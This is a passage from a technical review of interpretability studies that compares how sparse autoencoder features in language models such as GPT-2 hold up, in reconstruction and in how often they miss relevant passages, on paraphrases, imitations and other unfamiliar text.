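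Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 lists of activations from the new text. They tested it on recent web text, financial filings and prompts designed to make a model invent facts. On those last prompts, replacing GPT-2's activations with the original autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.041. With the adjusted autoencoder, the change was 0.002.

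The method does not change the part of the autoencoder that determines when features fire, so a label that predicts firing is exactly as accurate after the adjustment as before. But a label that describes a feature's effect might need to change. In one example, GPT-2 was about to predict the word "American". In the original dictionary, three active features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55. In the adjusted dictionary, the same features, with the same activations, favoured nationalities by 1.39.

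The researchers tested only one prompt, and they measured reconstruction and the effects of removing features rather than the accuracy of labels. Rotating the dictionary alone reduced the gap to zero, but their measure of how much the top features mattered to the output fell from 0.74 to 0.44. It rose to 0.96 when they also refitted the dictionary. Their work is better evidence that a dictionary can misrepresent what features contribute on unfamiliar text than that labels fail there.

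### Comparing the failure rates

Some of these results are easier to compare as missed instances, the share of relevant passages on which a feature stays silent.

| Study | Features | New text | Missed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Fairly common features in dictionaries of a million | Imitations of the feature's examples | 13–15% |
| Huang, Jiang and colleagues | Rare features in GPT-2, with 128 kept per input | Paraphrases | 42–53% |
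| Wang and colleagues | One chunk-level backtracking feature | Backtracking without cue words | 34% |
| Wang and colleagues | Two token-level backtracking features | Backtracking without cue words | over 95% |

Part of the difference comes from how closely each concept is tied to particular words. A passage about watermelons nearly always contains the word "watermelon", so a feature that detects the word will fire on almost any new passage about the fruit. Backtracking has no such word, and a writer can describe a blocked road and a new route without using "wait" or "but". A feature that fires only on those words will miss that passage.

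Tian and colleagues filtered out many of the features most likely to fail, and their count of 82 covers only features that already had high interpretability scores. Ma and colleagues kept the features that best separated two collections of text, a method that favours features tracking any difference between them, including vocabulary and style. Because of this selection, neither sample is representative of a whole dictionary, and the two are probably biased in opposite directions.

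The tests also differ in difficulty. An imitation usually keeps the vocabulary of the original examples, while a paraphrase changes some of it. Wang and colleagues' rewriting model removed the words that the token-level features relied on, and Gemini could keep adjusting its texts until a feature failed.

The gap is also wider because the studies count failures differently. The 82 features in Tian and colleagues' study fired on no more than half of the new text, whereas a few counterexamples were enough to count against any of the 248 reasoning candidates. Many features that did well on imitations would probably also fail part of Gemini's test, since a feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 still misses about a tenth of the new text, and a persistent search could find many of those misses.

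Researchers would need to change one factor at a time to find out how much each matters. For instance, they could run Gemini's search on the watermelon feature, or measure how often the rejected reasoning features fire on ordinary paraphrases of reasoning text. If those features fired on 85% of the paraphrases, "reasoning" would still be a poor description of what they represent, but they would fail to fire about as rarely as the average feature in Tian and colleagues' largest dictionaries.
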